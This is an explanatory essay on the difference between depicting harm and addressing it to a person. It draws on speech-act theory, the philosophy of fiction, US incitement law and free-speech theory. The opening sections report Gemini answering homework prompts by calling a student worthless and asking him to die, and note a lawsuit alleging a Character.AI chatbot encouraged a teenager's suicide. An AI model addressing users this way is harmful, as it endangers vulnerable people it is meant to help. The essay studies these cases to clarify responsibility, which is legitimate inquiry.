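# Depicting harm and directing it at a person: the ethics, evidence and law of harmful second-person address

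## What does it mean to address harmful content to someone?

Films, songs, novels and news reports often depict harm, meaning that they show or describe it without asking their audience to do anything. A film in which a character dies by suicide is an example. Address means speaking to someone as the intended recipient, with or without the word "you", as when a voice message tells its listener to die. Philosophers, courts and suicide researchers have all had to ask whether this difference matters. Chatbots both write stories and reply to their users, so depiction and address can now appear a line apart in the same conversation.

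In a clear case of address from November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was getting homework help from Gemini, Google's chatbot, with his sister beside him. CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* that Gemini called him a burden on society and asked him to die.

The shared transcript of the exchange, Google's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults*, is mostly dull. The student pastes in questions from a gerontology course, about retirement income, scams, elder abuse and memory, and asks for paragraphs or plainer wording. The last prompt contains two true/false quiz items, one about children in grandparent-headed households and one about whether people's social networks grow as they age. The reply is ten short sentences that answer neither item. The first two single out the student, the next six call him worthless in different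 ways, and the last two are requests that he die.

Google told CBS News that large language models, the kind of program behind Gemini, sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, from Tom's Guide, quotes a second Google statement from X, which said that this appeared to be an "isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that Google was working to disable further sharing of the chat. The siblings thought the message was more serious than "non-sensical" implied. They told CBS News that such a message could lead someone who was alone and already considering self-harm to act on those thoughts. A Florida mother had by then sued another company, Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged her 14-year-old son to take his life.

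Some Reddit users suspected that someone had manipulated Gemini into giving the reply. Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether manipulation could produce such a reply. The transcript shows no request for a story, a character or a game. So there was no fictional frame, meaning a shared understanding that the words were part of a story and not sincerely meant. Philosophers of fiction dispute whom "you" refers to in a story, but here it could only refer to the person at the keyboard.

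The same transcript also depicts harm in many places. Gemini had described elder abuse several times, and a passage the student pasted in defined emotional abuse as insulting, humiliating or threatening someone. Those passages were part of the coursework, whereas the final message treated its reader in roughly the way they described.

### Four features

A harmful message addressed to someone can combine four features. Its grammar can address the recipient directly, with the word "you". It can have force, which means that it urges the recipient to do something. It can be targeted, which means that somebody chose a particular person or a narrow group to receive it. Finally, the speaker can know about the recipient's state, for example that the recipient is grieving or has talked of suicide.

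Second-person grammar, directive force, targeting and knowledge of the recipient can each occur without the others. The proverb "You can't take it with you" has only the grammar. A "Keep out" sign on a gate is an instruction, but it doesn't use the word "you", and whoever put it up had no particular reader in mind. Someone who sends a film about a suicide to one acquaintance, with no note and no idea how that person is doing, has targeted a recipient without urging anything. A singer who learns that one fan is in despair and then performs her usual songs knows about that fan, but has neither singled the fan out nor urged the fan to do anything.

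Gemini's message had the grammar and, on its face, the force of harmful address. It reached one person because he was the one typing, not because anyone had selected him. His prompts were about his course and revealed almost nothing about his mood. The siblings' worry about a lonelier reader shows why it helps to consider the speaker's knowledge separately from the other features. How much harm a message does depends on the reader's state, whether or not the speaker knows about it. The speaker's knowledge mostly affects blame, although a speaker who knows a person well can also choose the words that will hurt most.

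In English, "you" can mean a particular person or people in general. Earlier in the same chat, Gemini's advice was that if you suspect abuse, you should not hesitate to report it. That "you" means people in general. A rough test is whether "anyone who" can replace "you" without changing the meaning, and "anyone who suspects abuse should report it" is the same advice. The substitution fails with the final message, which was addressed at the start to "you and only you". Horoscopes and advertising slogans fall somewhere in between, since their writers mean everybody but readers may still feel singled out.

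A writer can also quote a harmful message without addressing it to the reader. CBS News printed Gemini's message in full, including every "you" and both uses of "please", without asking its readers to die. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a related example. Someone who overhears the words "shut the door" cannot yet conclude that anybody has given a command, because the speaker may have been saying "I intend to shut the door". But a person who copies out Gemini's ten sentences and sends them to someone in despair may well be urging the recipient to die, even if the sentences are in quotation marks.

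### What is said, what is done and what follows

The idea of force comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 Harvard lectures were published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He distinguished three things that happen when a person speaks. The locutionary act is uttering meaningful words. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as promising, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is producing an effect on the hearer, such as persuading or frightening them. The distinction has since gained "something like canonical status", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012).

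A speaker can use the same sentence, with the same meaning, to do different things. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, according to the encyclopedia's entry on speech acts. The entry also offers a way to tell an illocutionary act from an effect. Under the right conditions, a person can urge someone just by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", whereas saying "I hereby persuade you" is not enough to persuade anyone.

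Urging belongs to a family of acts that the philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, named directives: attempts by a speaker to get the hearer to do something. The family is broad. Searle counts orders, requests, begging, invitations and advice as members, and the attempt may be as mild as a suggestion or as fierce as an insistence. He writes the common structure as

! ↑ W (H does A)

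The exclamation mark stands for the point of the act, which is to get somebody to do something. W is the state of mind the act expresses, a want or wish, and the brackets hold its content, that the hearer H does some future action A. The arrow shows what Searle calls direction of fit. He illustrates it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If both lists say bacon but the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by changing his list. The shopper can't, because his purchases were supposed to match his list. Directives are like the shopper's list because the hearer's actions are supposed to match them, while descriptions, like the detective's list, are supposed to match what happens.

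This separates depiction from urging more clearly than the pronoun does, because a description of a death can be true or false, while a request that someone die can only be complied with or not. Gemini's message contained both kinds of sentence. The statement that the student was a burden on society is a false claim. The closing "please" belongs to a request, and the encyclopedia lists the word among the phrases that speakers commonly use to turn another kind of sentence into one.

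Many directives contain no imperative. "You're standing on my foot" is literally a report, but most hearers take it as a demand to move. On the encyclopedia's account, a remark counts as an indirect request only if the speaker intends the hearer to take it that way and the hearer can feasibly recognize that intention. Asking whether a smoker means to quit may show a hope that they will without suggesting it. The philosopher Bertolet argues that supposed indirect requests can all be read as mere signs of what the speaker wants. The dispute matters for harmful messages because a speaker can tell someone that their family would be better off without them and later claim, correctly, never to have asked for anything.

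Gemini may not have urged anything, because the encyclopedia ties speech acts to what a speaker means. Its example is a man who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep and so makes no promise. If a language model means nothing by its output, its message resembles the sleeper's sentence, and this is probably the best case for Google's word "non-sensical". Searle's theory does not show that Gemini urged something. He holds that a person who makes an insincere request still expresses a want, but that person is awake and intends the hearer to understand. The message can affect the hearer in either case. Reddy told CBS News, in *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, that his heart raced and that he had trouble sleeping in the days afterwards.

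### One sentence in five settings

A harmless sentence shows how much depends on the setting. Take "You should leave tonight".

In a play, one sister says it to another. In a novel told in the second person, the narrator says it to the "you" whose evening the book recounts. A self-help book on bad jobs or bad marriages says it to any reader who recognises the situation. A radio announcer says it to a town below a rising river. A woman texts it to a friend whose fears she has been listening to all week.

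| Setting | The word "you" | Force | Targeting | Knowledge of the recipient's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line between characters | Yes, for a character | Inside the story only | Inside the story only | Inside the story only |
| Narrator of a second-person novel | Yes, a fictional "you" | Inside the story only | No reader chosen | None of the reader |
| Self-help book | Yes, for anyone whom the advice fits | Yes | No, readers select themselves | A guess about a type of person |
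| Radio appeal | Yes, for everyone in the area | Yes | In part, since it picks out one town | Of the danger, but of no individual |
| Private message | Yes, for this hearer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The play and the novel are nearly alike in this respect, although the novel feels more personal. A theatregoer watches someone else receive the advice, whereas a reader of the novel may take on the role of the person receiving it. Still, a reader who put the novel down and packed a bag would have misunderstood it, while a reader who did the same after reading the self-help book would have understood it.

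The meaning of "tonight" also changes. In the radio appeal and the text message, it means a particular night. In the book, it means whichever night a reader reaches the page, perhaps twenty years after the author wrote it. The text message has all four features only because of who sent it. A stranger sending the same text would lack the knowledge, and from a man with a grudge it might be a threat.

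### The American test for incitement

United States law developed some of these distinctions in cases about political speech. The modern definition of incitement, the kind of advocacy that a state may punish, comes from a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio. He invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm, and film of the rally showed hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, he said there might be revenge if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

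The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), reversed the conviction and struck down the statute because it punished mere advocacy. A state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when three conditions hold together:

- Direction: the speaker aims the words at inciting or producing lawless action.
- Imminence: the action in view is about to happen, as opposed to happening at some later time.
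- Likelihood: the words are likely to bring that action about.

The Court drew on an earlier decision that contrasted abstract teaching about the moral necessity of violence with preparing a group for violence and "steeling it to such action". The ideas might be identical in both cases, but the speaker is doing something different to the people who hear them.

The three conditions match the four features only loosely. Direction is close to force but adds the speaker's purpose. Imminence has no counterpart among the features, though it separates the radio appeal from the self-help book, because even if the sentence had urged a burglary, a book's author could hardly have been aiming at a crime on any particular night. Knowledge of the hearer's state can affect likelihood, since words that don't move most people may move someone already close to acting. The pronoun is irrelevant to the test.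 The test also concerns lawless action, and whether urging a person to die meets that requirement is a separate difficulty.

Four years later the Court considered speech aimed at nobody in particular. At an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University in May 1970, a sheriff and his deputies were clearing 100 to 150 demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess said loudly, with an expletive, that "we'll take" the street "later", or possibly "again". The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. The Indiana courts upheld his conviction, reasoning that Hess had meant to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed.

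The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Two witnesses had testified that Hess did not seem to be exhorting the crowd or speaking to any particular person or group, and that he was no louder than the people around him. The Court held that because his statement was "not directed to any person or group of persons", he was not advocating any action "in the normal sense". At worst he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time, and nothing showed that his words were intended or likely to produce imminent disorder. The state also could not treat his words as "fighting words", a category covering personal insults, because he had his back to the sheriff, who did not think the remark was meant for him personally.

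Justice Rehnquist, joined by two colleagues, wrote in dissent that a loud sentence spoken while facing a crowd can be an exhortation, and that the trial court was free to disbelieve the two witnesses. He thought the evidence allowed a finding that Hess was talking to the crowd, and did not argue that a state may punish remarks made to the world at large. The justices therefore disagreed about whether Hess had addressed anyone, and his wording did not resolve the question because he used the pronoun "we".

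## When a story says "you", who is being spoken to?

When a character in a play tells her sister to leave tonight, she isn't advising the audience. It is less clear whether readers are being advised when a narrator says the same thing to "you", and even less clear when they have been choosing what "you" does. Philosophers of fiction mostly agree that authors don't give an order just by writing one into a story. They disagree about what authors are doing instead, and this affects in which stories an order counts as only fictional.

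### Pretending, prompting and inviting

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a newspaper report about property taxes with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, where a young lieutenant potters in a garden outside Dublin in 1916. The reporter makes assertions, so she commits herself to the truth of what she writes, should have evidence for it, and is insincere if she doesn't believe it. None of these rules bind Murdoch, and it is no criticism of her that the lieutenant never existed. Searle argues that she pretends to assert things, as a player at charades pretends to be Richard Nixon. Someone who impersonates Nixon to fool the Secret Service is pretending in a different sense, because he means to deceive.

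On this account, the conventions of storytelling suspend the usual commitments without changing what the words mean. Searle concludes that no feature of the wording can mark a text as fiction. A command in a story can therefore match a real one word for word.

Searle worked mainly with assertions, but his account extends easily to orders. He says that Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson making statements about Sherlock Holmes. An author could likewise pretend to be a jailer giving orders. Searle treats plays differently, comparing the text of a play to a cake recipe because it consists mostly of serious instructions to actors about what to pretend. A script with the line "Leave tonight" contains a real directive, which the actor follows by saying the line.

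Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) gives the reader a larger role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains, Walton starts from children who treat tree stumps as bears, using the stumps as props in a game of make-believe. A novel is also a prop, and its function is to prescribe what readers imagine. Readers are to imagine an order inside the story just as they imagine the rest of it.

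Readers can also imagine things about themselves. Walton separates the world of the work from the world of the game that each person plays with it. *Videogames as Self-involving Interactive Fictions* (Robson and Meskin, 2016) gives the example of a theatregoer who, on Walton's view, fictionally listens to Hamlet's soliloquy, although the play contains no such listener. Threats can work this way too. In the 1903 film *The Great Train Robbery*, a bandit faces the camera and fires his revolver six times. The film's catalogue, quoted in Silent London's *The Great Train Robbery's parting shot* (2017), describes him firing "point-blank at each individual in the audience". In Walton's terms, each viewer can imagine being shot at without becoming a character in the film.

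Gregory Currie defines fiction by what the author wants from the audience. Someone who gives a command wants obedience, while someone who tells a story wants the audience to make believe that it is true. Both hope to succeed partly because the audience recognises what they want. García-Carpintero (2007), in *Fiction-Making as a Gricean Illocutionary Type*, sets out Currie's definition in full. Call some feature of the utterance φ, some feature of the audience χ, and the thing to be imagined P. The utterance is fictive if the speaker wants every listener or reader with χ to go through four steps:

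1. They notice φ in the utterance.
2. They see that the speaker put φ there on purpose.
3. They conclude from step 2 that the speaker wants them to imagine P.
4. They imagine P because of that conclusion.

An author might begin with "Once upon a time", which signals fiction to readers who know the convention. If the story then says that a jailer orders a prisoner to kneel, the author wants readers to imagine the order, not to kneel themselves.

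On Currie's account, the only real request in a story is the invitation to imagine. Searle counts invitations as directives, so a second-person story about a suicide may be a sincere invitation to imagine dying. That is very different from urging the reader to die. But the reader actually does the imagining, which may not be equally safe for everyone.

The three philosophers also disagree about what makes a text fiction. For Searle, the author decides. For Walton, it depends on the text's function, which he thinks the author's intentions only partly determine. He even allows that natural cracks in a rock could be fiction, which critics, including Currie, think stretches the word too far. In a later paper, *Standing in the last ditch*, Currie contrasts two ways of offering people something to imagine. One is to give them something suited to the purpose, and the other is to make clear that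 one intends them to use it that way.

This dispute matters in practice when a language model produces the story. If a program intends nothing, then neither Searle nor Currie can call its output fiction unless some person, perhaps the user who asked for a story, supplies the intention. The output is easier to classify as fiction on Walton's account, because the user can treat the text as a prop whoever or whatever produced it.

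In *The poet affirmeth*, Viebahn (2024) rejects the idea that authors only pretend to assert things or invite readers to imagine them. Viebahn argues from plot twists that authors can commit themselves to what they write, and can even lie. This commitment concerns the story, so an author who misleads readers about which character dies has made no claim about the readers' own lives.

### Characters called "you"

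Literary scholars have found it harder to say who "you" is. In her introduction to a 1994 journal issue on second-person narrative, Monika Fludernik defined it as narrative that refers to its main character by a pronoun of address, usually "you". This excludes novels that only address their "dear reader". Brian Richardson, in *Unnatural Voices* (2006), distinguished three forms. In the standard form, "you" is a particular character with a past and troubles. The hypothetical form is written like a self-help guide, with instructions to "you" that gradually become the story of one person's life. In the autotelic form, "you" is sometimes the actual reader.

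Italo Calvino's *If on a winter's night a traveler* is the usual example of the last form. It opens by telling "you" that you are about to start reading Calvino's new novel, which is true of anyone who has just opened it. Soon "you" are a man who returns a faulty copy to a bookshop and meets a woman there, a description that no longer fits most readers.

David Herman calls "you" "doubly deictic" when it points both to a character inside the story and to the reader outside it, and the reader can't comfortably settle on either. Deictic words, such as "here" and "you", refer to different things depending on the situation in which someone uses them. Sandrine Sorlin's *The Stylistics of "You"* (2022) examines novels alongside advertisements, political slogans and tweets, and argues that the pronoun's effect varies with its linguistic and social setting.

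A fictional "you" can therefore refer to the reader, though it can do so without asking the reader to do anything. Calvino's opening both refers to the reader and makes a request, since it advises "you" to relax. A reader who actually relaxes has understood it correctly. The trip to the bookshop is different, because no reader needs to make it. Both passages use the same pronoun, and readers tell them apart by asking what the author could sensibly want them to do.

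### Games in which the player is a character

In a game, the player's choices determine what "you" does. Robson and Meskin call video games "self-involving interactive fictions", meaning fictions that are about their consumers because the consumers interact with them. According to their *Still Self-Involved*, when a player of *Dark Souls* has her character attack a skeleton with a sword, it becomes fictionally true that the player herself attacks it. This is true only in her session, since the game's makers have never met her and a plot summary wouldn't mention her.

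Robson and Meskin's main evidence is the way people talk. If Bill uses Spider-Man to defeat a villain called Galactus, a friend watching can naturally say "You beat Galactus". It would be very odd to tell someone watching *Doctor Who* that he had beaten the Daleks. One could object that "You beat Galactus" is shorthand for a fact about the real world, such as that Bill cleared the final level. Robson and Meskin answer that players move from "Bill beat Galactus" to "Galactus ran away" without any sense of changing the subject, and the second remark is plainly about the story. Other philosophers say that the character acts as the player's proxy, so the player is not identical with the character even in the fiction. On either view, the player has a tie to the events that a novel's reader lacks. Robson and Meskin exclude Calvino's novel from their category because its readers change nothing by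 reading.

Suppose a player of a text adventure, a game played entirely in written sentences, types "go north" in a dark cave and the program prints "You die". On Robson and Meskin's view, the sentence is about her within the fiction. But it isn't said against her, because it states the result of a move under rules she chose to play by, it contains no request, and anyone else who went north in the same position would read the same words.

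The fictional version of the player also has very little detail. The "you" who dies in the cave has made the player's choices but has almost none of her biography. Robson and Meskin borrow Walton's example of a child who pushes a toy truck across the floor and imagines driving it, but doesn't imagine how he got his licence. Similarly, players of the racing game *Wipeout* imagine accelerating and firing missiles, but usually imagine nothing about their own personality or appearance.

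Robson and Meskin suggest that self-involvement helps to explain why games attract so much moral alarm, though they don't claim that the alarm is justified. Critics of a violent game object to the player fictionally committing the violence, as well as to the violence on screen. If players can fictionally commit murder, they can also fictionally be murdered, and a game can threaten its audience more directly than Porter's film could.

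### How a real request gets through

Searle points out that a novel can contain statements the author means seriously. His example is the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, which he takes to be Tolstoy's own assertion. A novel can also contain serious directives, as when Harriet Beecher Stowe leaves the plot at the end of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and tells her American readers what they can do about slavery. Authors can also convey a message without stating it, as in most fables printed without a moral.

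In a short story by Julio Cortázar, a landowner in a green velvet armchair reads a novel about two lovers who plan a murder. In the last lines, the killer enters a room and finds a man in a green velvet armchair, reading a novel. García-Carpintero imagines a version in which the landowner's estate manager has overheard the plot and is afraid to report it openly. The manager writes the novel under a pseudonym and makes sure his employer reads it, hoping he will recognise the details. The novel would then be both a fiction and a warning, and someone with worse motives could use the same method to threaten.

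García-Carpintero counts only communicative intentions, which a speaker expects to fulfil by getting the audience to recognise them. The manager has such an intention. A novelist who secretly hopes that a reader will come to harm has not urged anyone to do anything, though the hope may make the novelist a worse person.

A narrator can also use facts about the actual reader. Calvino does this harmlessly, because he knows only that his readers are reading. Personalised picture books print a child's name, which usually delights the child. Such facts therefore don't turn a story into a directive. But they add detail to a "you" that usually has little, and the more that figure shares with the reader, such as a name, a job and a recent bereavement, the harder it is for the reader to regard it as someone else.

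Or the reader may stop treating the exchange as fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which people who make believe keep two models in mind, one of reality and one of the imagined world, and don't normally act on the second. The psychologist Angeline Lillard writes that a pretender must be aware of both situations, "or else (s)he is mistaken, not pretending". A reader's mistake doesn't change what the author meant. But in a live exchange the other party may notice the mistake, and if they then carry on, they are no longer relying on a shared pretence.

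Finally, a character can ask the audience to do something outside the game. Wikipedia's *Fourth wall* gives the example of Peter Pan, who asks the audience to clap to revive the fairy Tinker Bell. Searle's account of pretending explains why this is still play, even though the clapping is real. A person pretends to do one thing by actually doing something smaller, as when an actor pretends to hit someone by really swinging an arm. In the same way, the children in the audience pretend to save a fairy by really clapping. A request for real self-injury can't work like this, because the part really done would be the harmful part.

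### Four tests and a prisoner

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a command or threat in a story.

- **Who could comply?** An order to draw a sword is one that only the character can obey. An order to close the laptop is one that only the person can obey.
- **What would count as a mistake?** Searle uses this test to find out what an author is committed to. If Holmes takes an impossible route across London, Conan Doyle has blundered, whereas it is no blunder that Watson never lived. If the reader could correct a sentence by pointing to her own life, the sentence is at least partly about her.
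- **Does the reader still take it as fiction, and can the speaker tell?**
- **What happens when she steps out of the story?** A partner who is only playing can stop and answer in their own voice.

In an interactive story, a user might play Mara, a smuggler locked in a tower, while a partner writes everyone else. The partner could be a friend, a paid game master or a chatbot with a borrowed name, such as the Daenerys chatbot in the Florida mother's lawsuit. The jailer tells Mara that she won't live to see the morning and orders her to kneel. Mara can kneel, nothing in the scene depends on the user's real life, and the user is enjoying herself. The threat is violent and in the second person, but it is directed only at Mara, within the story.

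Next the jailer says that nobody will miss her, since her brother no longer calls. Mara has no brother, but the user does, and she mentioned him an hour earlier while apologising for a slow reply. The sentence can now be wrong about the user herself. The partner may still be playing, because some people bring their own grief into a game on purpose, and a partner who had agreed to that beforehand would be doing as asked. Without such an agreement, the user has reason to wonder whether the partner has stopped playing.

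She writes, as herself, that this has upset her, and asks whether her partner means her or her character, Mara. A partner who stops speaking as the jailer and answers her has kept the story separate from the real conversation. If the partner replies, still as the jailer, that he means her, then speaking through a character no longer makes any difference.

Suppose the jailer then tells "you" to die. The first test doesn't settle who is meant, because both Mara and the user could die. Most orders in adventure stories can be obeyed only in the story, which is probably why players seldom need to think about who is being addressed. Orders to die or to hurt oneself are an exception, so the answer depends on the other three tests. In the opening scene, the order would have been addressed to Mara. After the remark about the brother and the unanswered question, the user can reasonably take it as addressed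 to her, and a partner who understood her messages would know that.

### Whose understanding counts?

Two of these tests depend on the reader, but Searle holds that the author alone decides whether a work is fiction, while readers decide whether it is literature. One might object that a fictional frame protects nobody if only the author recognises it. Searle himself writes of a "contract between author and reader" and concedes that fiction would look like lying to someone who didn't know its conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Derek Matravers thinks that reading a vivid narrative is the same experience whether the reader believes it is fact, believes it is fiction or doesn't know. Stacie Friend disputes this and argues that readers approach fact and fiction with different expectations. If Matravers is even partly right, the word "novel" on a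 cover protects readers less than authors might hope.

If readers decided who "you" refers to, every author would be responsible for how the most suggestible reader interpreted the book. A thriller writer would have made a real threat as soon as one reader mistook a fictional threat for a real one.

The best reply is that, in Currie's definition, an author intends a certain response from people with some feature χ, such as knowing what a novel is. The book can badly hurt a reader who lacks χ, but its author hasn't ordered that reader to do anything. The definition is much stricter in a private exchange, where the intended audience is one person. A speaker who can see that this person no longer takes the words as a story can't sincerely intend her to respond as though she did. The author's intention still decides the matter, but the author's knowledge of the reader limits what that intention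 can be.

Matravers distinguishes representations, which show us events we can do nothing about, from confrontations, which happen around us and leave us able to act. An interactive story is both a representation of Mara's tower and a confrontation between two parties, either of whom can stop. Mara's partner can ask in one line how the other party is taking the story, which a novelist can't find out from each reader.

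The reply doesn't cover a user who has lost track of the story without showing it. In that case, her partner has done only what a novelist does, and the order was still Mara's, even if the user acts on it.

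## Is urging a person a different wrong from depicting the same harm?

Suppose a user receives a message ordering her to die, outside any story, and she deletes it, goes to bed and comes to no harm. The speaker may still have wronged her in a way that a film about a suicide would not have.

Philosophers answer this question in three main ways. On the standing view, address is a wrong of its own, because urging someone to die denies that person's standing as an equal. On the risk view, address matters only as evidence of what the speaker wanted, how likely harm was and how vulnerable the hearer was. On the choice view, most speakers are not responsible for what follows, because the hearer's own decision comes between the words and the harm.

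### Claiming an authority that nobody has

The philosopher Stephen Darwall's best-known example is a person standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, and he might move because pain is bad and he can end it. Or you could demand that he get off. The demand gives him a further reason that exists only because you have the authority to make demands about your own foot. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall calls this a second-personal reason. It makes the person addressed answerable to the speaker, "if not for compliance, then at least to give consideration".

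The review of Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a private who ignores a sergeant's order to do push-ups. The private has in some sense wronged the sergeant, whose authority is the reason to do the push-ups, and not just made a mistake about what would be good for himself.

Darwall was mostly explaining claims that people are entitled to make, but his account also suggests what is wrong with telling someone to die. Nobody has the authority to demand that. A speaker who demands it claims authority over whether the hearer lives, and treats her as if she had to justify being alive. She can ignore the demand, as a civilian can ignore the sergeant, but the speaker has still claimed that authority. A filmmaker who shows a character dying claims no such authority over viewers.

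This account has a gap, because harmful messages are often phrased as requests rather than demands. Gemini's message to the student used the word "please", and a request leaves the hearer free to refuse. But a request still assumes that the speaker is entitled to raise the matter, which is why it is presumptuous for a stranger to ask to read your diary, however politely.

Insult explains part of the difference between address and depiction. The philosopher Helen Daly defines insults as expressions of a lack of due regard. On that definition, a person can insult someone who is too cheerful to mind, so the wrong doesn't depend on its effect. But a contemptuous documentary about a town also insults its residents, whether or not it was made for them, so insult can't be the whole difference.

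Rae Langton argues that speech can subordinate people, making them inferior as well as describing them that way. Notes on Langton's work from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of a "Whites only" sign. One effect of the sign is to keep Black people away, but putting it up also orders them to leave, ranks them as inferior and legitimates discrimination by white people. The notes add that ranking takes authority, just as a call of "fault" settles the matter only when it comes from the umpire.

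Langton thinks speakers need authority to subordinate anyone, which is hard to combine with the objection drawn from Darwall that the speaker has none. The two views fit together better if speakers can acquire authority they weren't entitled to. Langton argues that they can in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015), because hearers tend to accommodate a speaker by assuming that whatever the speech requires, including authority, is already in place. Her examples of authority range from a slave master to a doctor. A doctor who told a depressed patient that his life was worthless could lower his standing in a way that a passing drunk could not.

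If authority grows partly because nobody objects, then objecting can help to stop that growth. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, suggests that people can answer harmful speech by contradicting it or by undermining the power that makes it harmful. Reviewers and other viewers can do this for a film, but when a private message arrives, usually only the recipient is there to object. Jennifer Hornsby's related work on silencing stresses that a speaker depends on her hearers to recognise what she is doing. If everyone around a person treats her as worthless, they may no longer recognise even her protests.

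### Address as a sign of danger

Defenders of the risk view can explain, without mentioning standing, why telling someone to die is usually worse than showing a death. Unlike most film-makers, someone who sends such a message usually means harm, has usually chosen a person it might hurt, and often knows that person well.

John Stuart Mill's example of the corn dealer is an early argument of this kind. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Mill says that a newspaper should be free to call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but that a speaker may deserve punishment for saying so to an excited mob outside a dealer's house. The critic says the same thing to an audience in both cases, but the cases differ in the audience's mood and in whether anyone has time to answer before harm occurs.

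Criminal law raises the issue through solicitation, which means asking or encouraging someone to commit a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Culpability of Solicitee* explains that this is an offence in American federal law whether or not the other person commits the crime. Legal theorists debate why. The request may itself be the wrong, or the solicitor may have done little more than talk until the other person decides to act. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), judge people by the risks they believe they are imposing on others and by their reasons for imposing them. On that approach, the words matter because of the danger the solicitor believed they would create, and a solicitor resembles someone who fires a gun at a person and misses.

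Weston (2024) makes a similar complaint about international law in *Genocidal Speech and Speech Act Theory*. Weston argues that lawyers have attached too much importance to the idea that incitement to genocide is an illocutionary act, something the speaker does in speaking, and too little to causation.

The political theorist Jeffrey Howard treats urging harm differently from depicting it because urging endangers people. In *Dangerous Speech* (2019), he defends a duty not to endanger people by advocating clearly wrongful harm. He explains in later work on social media platforms that encouraging violence against innocent people wrongs them by endangering them, even if no violence follows. The duty applies whether someone writes a pamphlet for thousands of readers or whispers to one person.

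The duty doesn't transfer easily to suicide. Howard (2018), in *Should we ban dangerous speech?*, begins with Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015. In cases like that, extremist writers endanger people outside their audience. When someone urges a person to die, the hearer is also the potential victim, and on many views suicide violates nobody else's rights. To cover suicide, Howard's argument would need an extra premise, such as a duty not to endanger people by exploiting their despair. Most people would probably accept that premise, but it differs from a duty not to urge crimes.

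### The hearer's own decision

The choice view comes from an argument that the philosopher Tim Scanlon made in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) and later disowned. He asked what powers people could give a government while still regarding themselves as autonomous, meaning that they decide for themselves what to believe and do. His answer, which he called the Millian principle, rules out two justifications for restricting speech. The first is that hearers would come to believe something false. The second is that hearers would act harmfully, if the words would lead to the act only by persuading them that it was worth doing.

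In one of Scanlon's examples, someone advises another adult to rob a bank. Scanlon thinks that if the other adult does so, the decision is his own and the adviser is not legally responsible for the robbery. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the paper question whether the adviser is less responsible than the getaway driver. They also draw from the paper a distinction between speech that changes a person's reasons for acting, as orders, threats, rewards and new means do, and speech that only helps the person see reasons that were already there. On this view, a government may punish the first but not the second.

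The argument is strongest for a work like David Hume's essay on suicide, which argues that taking one's own life need not breach any duty to God, to others or to oneself. Some readers might be persuaded and die by suicide. A government that banned the essay for that reason would be deciding for every adult which arguments about death they may hear.

Scanlon's principle works much less well for a message telling one person to die. It also covers false beliefs, so a government could not cite them as grounds for stopping someone from falsely telling a desperate man that his children would be glad if he died. Scanlon assumed hearers in full command of their faculties, which might exclude some of these cases, but people in despair are often legally competent adults.

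Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, describes his earlier appeal to autonomy as a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". He had already seen a problem in that the principle seemed to forbid laws against false advertising. He now starts from the interests that free speech protects: expressing oneself, hearing what others think and living in a society where others can do the same. Whether a restriction is justified depends on whether it threatens those interests. He keeps the rule about false beliefs for public discussion, where people need to make up their own minds and governments have obvious motives to interfere.

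Howard (2019), in *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, collects three objections to the original argument. First, some abuse doesn't try to persuade anybody, as when a speaker harasses or threatens someone face to face. Second, hearers are potential victims, and may want protection from what speech leads others to do. Third, some speech changes people without giving them anything to evaluate. The first and third objections apply to a message in which the writer calls the reader worthless and asks him to die. The message gives him almost nothing to evaluate, and if it works, it probably works by wearing him down.

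The argument still has a defender in Godfrey-Smith (2026), whose *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* keeps the idea that making up one's mind has a special status and uses it to protect speech that leaves the hearer's choice intact. Threats aren't protected because they interfere with choice, and he treats some hostile speech as a borderline case between interfering and respectfully offering reasons. Messages urging suicide seem to be borderline in this way, since they don't force the hearer to do anything but don't contribute to a discussion either.

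Greenawalt (1989), in *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language*, draws this boundary by what an utterance does. Situation-altering utterances, such as promises, offers, many threats and orders from someone with authority, change the hearer's obligations or options. Greenawalt thinks there is little free-speech reason to protect them. Statements of fact and opinion are at the other end of the range. Requests and encouragements, which he calls weak imperatives, lie in between because they don't change the hearer's situation but aim more at action than at belief. A weak imperative can also be a short way of giving an opinion, as when a campaigner tells a crowd to refuse military service. Greenawalt would protect public urging on moral or political grounds more strongly than private urging for personal ends.

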